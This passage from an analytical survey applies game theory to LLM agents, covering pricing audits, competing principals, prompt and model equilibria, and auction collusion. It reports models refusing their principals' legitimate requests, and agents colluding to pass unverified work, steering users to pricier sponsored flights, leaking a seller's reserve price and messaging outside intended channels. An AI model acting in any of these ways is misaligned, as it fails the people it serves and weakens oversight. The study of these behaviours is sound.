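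After the reward stopped, pairs with and without their memory had the same model and payoffs but behaved in opposite ways. Predicting their behavior therefore requires the transcript as well as the current payoffs. In a small test with GPT-6-Luna, agents that remembered only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, which suggests that the model was relying on the record of past rewards. Payoffs may have more influence while a practice is still forming, which could explain why damages worked in Garra's market and the penalty mostly failed here.

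Replacing one agent in a colluding pair did not stop the other from accepting unverified work. With the reward stopped, the remaining agent still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, in the order of the table, while the new agent never did. With the reward still running, the pair colluded again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, even when both agents were new. Using a new agent from a different model did not prevent collusion either.

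Letting complete logs through ended the problem at once. In 135 episodes with deliberately faulty work, agents that had colluded accepted it only twice.

This collusion is milder than price fixing because it began with a rule that nobody could satisfy. In further tests, GPT-6-Luna agents never lied to an auditor to protect their partner. Whether the collusion persists also depends on the task. When GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, they colluded in only 1 episode in 25 after being told that the reward had stopped.

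### Auditing prices for regret

If a regulator cannot tell from the payoffs or the prompt whether an agent will collude, it can look at the prices the agent charged. In 2024, Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed auditing pricing algorithms for regret, using the data the algorithms collect. A firm passes if its swap regret is low, meaning that it could not have earned noticeably more by consistently replacing one price with another.

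In the two-firm market above, firms with no swap regret must price competitively. Whatever the rival charges, a price of about 1.80 earns more than any higher price. If neither firm charges more than 1.80, then 1.61 earns more than any higher price. Repeating this argument, and a similar one for low prices, rules out every price except 1.47, the competitive price.

The advantage of using the audit on LLM agents is that its result doesn't depend on why prices are high. Two firms that both charge 1.925 fail the audit whether they fear retaliation or never tried other prices, because each could have earned 22% more by undercutting the other.

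More moderate overpricing is harder to detect. If both firms charge 1.69, the average price with the undercutting prompt, the best undercut raises profit by only about 5%. An audit that allows a 10% margin for error would clear them, even though customers pay 0.22 more than under competition. Detecting this overpricing requires a smaller margin, and therefore more data.

The audit can also flag firms that aren't colluding. The GPT-5 nano firms in Lee's market priced so high that they lost profit, and some of Garra's DeepSeek firms priced below the competitive level. Both kinds of firm have regret. A regulator can tell them apart by checking whether a lower or a higher price would have earned more profit, since only overpricing hurts customers.

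The auditor also needs to know what other prices would have earned, but an agent that settles on one price early leaves little evidence of this. Its owner could collect that evidence without changing the model by using ordinary code to shift the price slightly at random in some rounds and record the resulting sales.

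## Who the player is and which moves the game includes

An audit of prices assumes that each pricing agent acts for one firm and can only set a price. Before proving anything about a game, a theorist likewise specifies the players, the actions open to each, and what each player knows when it acts. With LLM agents, all three are uncertain. The model, its user and its developer may have different goals, so it may be unclear which of them is the player. Text and tools allow actions that the theorist did not list, and agents can accidentally reveal private information in conversation.

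### Competing principals

A commercial LLM agent usually acts for several principals at once. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to shape its models' behaviour, names three: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users of those products. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), developers train LLMs to rank the operator's system prompt above the user's messages.

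Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when operator and user want different things. A travel assistant had to recommend one of two flights, and its system prompt suggested favouring airlines that paid the company a commission. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much, but 18 of 23 models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poorer (49%). Theory predicts that a model will always recommend the cheaper flight if the player is the user, or the sponsored one if the player is the company, but most models did not consistently recommend either.

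In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a user prompt of about thirty tokens removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models tested, though the paper names harmful sponsored products as an exception. The developer may also have its own interests. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer who profits from engagement has a conflict of interest whenever engagement and the user's welfare diverge. Correcting the model's behaviour does not remove that conflict, because the developer makes its next decisions under the same incentive.

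### Leaks and missing moves

Bargaining theories usually assume that a seller's lowest acceptable price stays private. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives an example in which the seller's own agent reveals it. A woman asks $15,000 for her car and privately tells her agent that she would accept $12,000. The buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent names it. The buyer then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $11,500, and the agent says that this works and the seller seems motivated. Li and Shi blame such concessions on training that makes models defer to whoever they are talking to.

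They tested 13 models on negotiations and similar tasks. Nine failed their principal in less than 20% of runs. Three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing the principal's legitimate requests. A special prompt and further training both helped, but neither eliminated both leaks and refusals, because reducing one increased the other. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models against an LLM opponent to keep exploitable information private and resist manipulation. The trained models came close to proprietary ones on several measures of loyalty.

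A game's list of actions can include moves the agent won't make or omit moves it can make. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone", although it may keep information to itself. If Claude follows this norm, a user negotiating through Claude can't have it bluff about a better offer elsewhere, even where the equilibrium strategy includes bluffing. *LLM Active Alignment* (2026) points out that a small set of discrete actions describes an LLM agent poorly, since the agent acts by writing text.

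### Prompts as strategies

One option is to treat the deployer, the person or firm that puts the agent to work, as the player. The deployer's strategy is then its choice of prompt or model. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) develops this approach for prompts.

Each of two players, A and B, has a fixed model, fixed information and a set of prompts to choose from. If A uses prompt x, its model takes action a with probability γ_A(a | x), and similarly for B with prompt y. A's expected payoff is

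$$U_A(x,y)=\sum_{a,b}\gamma_A(a\mid x)\,\gamma_B(b\mid y)\,u_A(a,b).$$

A pair of prompts (x\*, y\*) is an LLM-Nash equilibrium if neither player can raise its expected payoff by changing its own prompt:

$$U_A(x^*,y^*)\ge U_A(x,y^*)\quad\text{and}\quad U_B(x^*,y^*)\ge U_B(x^*,y)$$

for all available prompts x and y.

Zhu's existence theorem states that at least one equilibrium exists if both sets of prompts are finite and the players may randomise over them. This follows from Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. Nash's theorem applies because, once the models and information are fixed, each pair of prompts gives each player one expected payoff, so the payoffs form a finite table.

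One proof of Nash's theorem uses a rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards any prompt that does better than that player's current mix. The rule is continuous, so by a fixed-point theorem it leaves some pair of mixes unchanged. At that pair no prompt does better, since otherwise the rule would shift probability towards it. The same proof works when players choose from a finite list of models. Ordinary code can draw the prompt at random, so playing a mixed equilibrium doesn't require the models to randomise, which they do poorly.

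An equilibrium in prompts need not be an equilibrium in actions. In Zhu's version of rock-paper-scissors, one of A's prompts makes its model play paper 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, while the other makes all three moves equally likely. B's prompts produce either equal chances or 30% rock, 40% paper and 30% scissors. Both players average a payoff of zero under every pair of prompts, so every pair is an equilibrium. But B would gain an average of 0.4 per round if it could always play scissors against the prompt that favours paper. If the prompt "always play scissors" were added to B's list, some of these pairs would no longer be equilibria.

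With a longer list of prompts, the prompt game can come close to the original game. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* reports that most models can follow an explicit instruction to play a best response to a given utility function. It adds that an agent given this instruction no longer does the strategic thinking itself, which removes much of the reason for using an LLM.

### Models as strategies

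*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) treats the models a deployer can choose from as the deployer's strategies. In the study, ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters played one another in five games. The table gives the average scores of four of these models against all opponents, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Chicken | Choosing quantities in a market | Stag hunt | Second-price auction |
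|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | 87.5 | 26.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 69.6 | 7.8 | 65.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.9 | 48.9 | 75.7 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.7 | 42.0 | 77.2 | 71.4 |

No model was best in every game, and size was only weakly correlated with score (0.37). In the fifth game, where players divide a budget among battlefields, all ten models scored about 50 because they played in almost the same way.

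The share of model pairs with a detectable difference levelled off only at about 150 runs, whereas earlier work found that about five repetitions make ordinary question-answering tests much more stable.

Mammadli and colleagues also tested programs that pick a model each round without knowing which one the opponent uses, and judged them on a combination of score and low running cost. Against fixed opponents, Thompson sampling beat the three other methods in every game. One of those methods was an LLM that read the record and chose a model. Thompson sampling still did worse than the best single model. In the quantity game, its combined result was 48, compared with 73 for Llama 3.1 8B, although a deployer wouldn't know in advance to pick that model.

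### A game between two deployers

Finding an equilibrium between deployers requires an average score for every pair of models. In the single-round games of Chicken, Granite 8B went straight 96% of the time and Granite 3B always swerved. Suppose they behave the same way with the payoffs from the earlier game of Chicken. Each model gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one goes straight, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If the models choose independently, their average scores over many runs are as follows.

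| | B deploys 8B | B deploys 3B |
|---|---|---|
| A deploys 8B | 0.36, 0.36 | 6.96, 2.16 |
| A deploys 3B | 2.16, 6.96 | 6.00, 6.00 |

The 6.96, for example, is 0.96 × 7 + 0.04 × 6. A does better with the 8B model if B deploys the 3B model, and with the 3B model if B deploys the 8B model. The game therefore has two equilibria in which the deployers choose different models.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each deployer picks the 8B model with probability q. Both models must then earn the same:

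$$0.36q+6.96(1-q)=2.16q+6(1-q),$$

which gives q of about 35%. Each driver goes straight a third of the time and earns 4.67, just as in the symmetric Nash equilibrium of Chicken itself. The deployers have reproduced that equilibrium with two models, neither of which plays it alone.

### What the repair costs

Treating deployers as players gives the game a definite objective, such as the firm's profit, and a finite set of strategies, so nobody has to work out an objective for the model itself. However, the payoff table has to be measured, and it describes particular versions of the models. Suppose an update makes the 8B model go straight only 30% of the time. A deployer using it then earns 6.3 against the 3B model, compared with 6 from using the 3B model instead. Against another copy of the updated model, the deployer earns 4.83, compared with 4.80 from using the 3B model. The updated model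 is the better choice whichever model the other deployer uses, so both deploy it and the old equilibria no longer exist.

If measurement error puts each score in the table up to e away from the true average, a deployer at a measured equilibrium could still gain up to 2e by switching. With an e of 0.02, scores of 4.83 and 4.80 would be too close to show which true average is higher.

The prediction also concerns the deployers, not their agents' moves. When A deploys the 8B model against the 3B model, the deployers are in equilibrium but their agents aren't, because A's agent still swerves 4% of the time although going straight would earn 7 instead of 6.

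Deployers must also notice when their choice puts them at a disadvantage. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* describes Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents traded goods for the company's employees for a week. Sellers represented by the stronger model, Opus, earned $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. Participants with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage, so they had little reason to switch.

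Results about the original game may also fail to hold when the deployers are treated as the players. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who report their costs or values to no-regret learners that play for them. In one example, two firms choose quantities, the price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2. With truthful reports, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, that agent produces more, the rival's agent produces less, and the firm's true profit rises to 1/32. If both firms can misreport, each reports a cost of 2/5 in equilibrium and earns only 1/50.

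Kolumbus and Nisan prove that an owner can gain from misreporting to its own agent, even in some games where the owner has a dominant strategy. They find the same incentive in repeated second-price auctions. A deployer could mislead an LLM agent through its prompt in the same way, though the gain depends on the rival's agent adjusting as a no-regret learner would.

If many deployers rely on one provider, the right player to model may be the provider rather than the deployer. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each provider maximises its clients' total payoff and that clients follow its advice. In its prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −2 and mutual defection gives each −4, while a lone cooperator gets −5 and a lone defector gets 0. If one provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and another advises the rest, the large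 provider tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly play each other, and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average −2.3 and the small one's average −0.4. If every provider advises clients in only one role, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game.

### An auction in which bidders can talk

A finite list of models doesn't limit what the agents do once they are running. The measured scores reflect unlisted moves only if the agents could make them during the tests. Mammadli and colleagues allowed only explicit game actions and left free-form messages to future work.

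Suppose three agents bid in a second-price auction for an item worth 30 to A, 27 to B and 12 to C. If all bid truthfully, A wins, pays 27 and gains 3. If the agents can message each other, A can offer B 8 to bid zero. If B accepts, A wins at a price of 12 and gains 30 − 12 − 8 = 10, B gains 8 instead of nothing, and the seller receives 15 less.

The argument for truthful bidding depended on a bid affecting only who wins the item. B's bid now also determines whether B receives 8 from A, so B does better by bidding zero than by bidding 27. A clock auction has the same weakness, because B can drop out early in exchange for the same payment. A might refuse to pay afterwards, but B risks nothing by cooperating, since it would have lost the auction anyway.

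A leaked bid alone can change the outcome of a first-price auction. Suppose A plans to bid 20 and B plans to bid 18, the equilibrium bids from the earlier example with three bidders. If A's agent reveals A's bid when B's agent asks, B can bid 21, win and gain 6. A loses the 10 it would have gained, and the item goes to B, who values it less.

A designer can try to close the channel with ordinary code that accepts only one number from each agent. But the owners can still talk, and if bids are public, agents can use them as signals, much as pricing agents have used public prices. Agents may also communicate outside the channels meant for them. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR published an investigation of agents that had communicated outside their intended setting. It is safer to add guarantees that don't depend on what the bidders say to each other. With a reserve price of 20, the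 seller in the second-price example would receive at least 20 from any sale, whatever A and B agree.

Some bidders can coordinate without a communication channel. Advertisers commonly leave their bidding to a buying platform, and Shaki and colleagues point out that one platform may act for several advertisers competing for the same slot. If A and B used the same platform, it could bid zero for B and raise their combined gain from 3 to 18. Whether it would depends on whether it maximises its clients' total gain or each client's own, which the auction rules don't specify.
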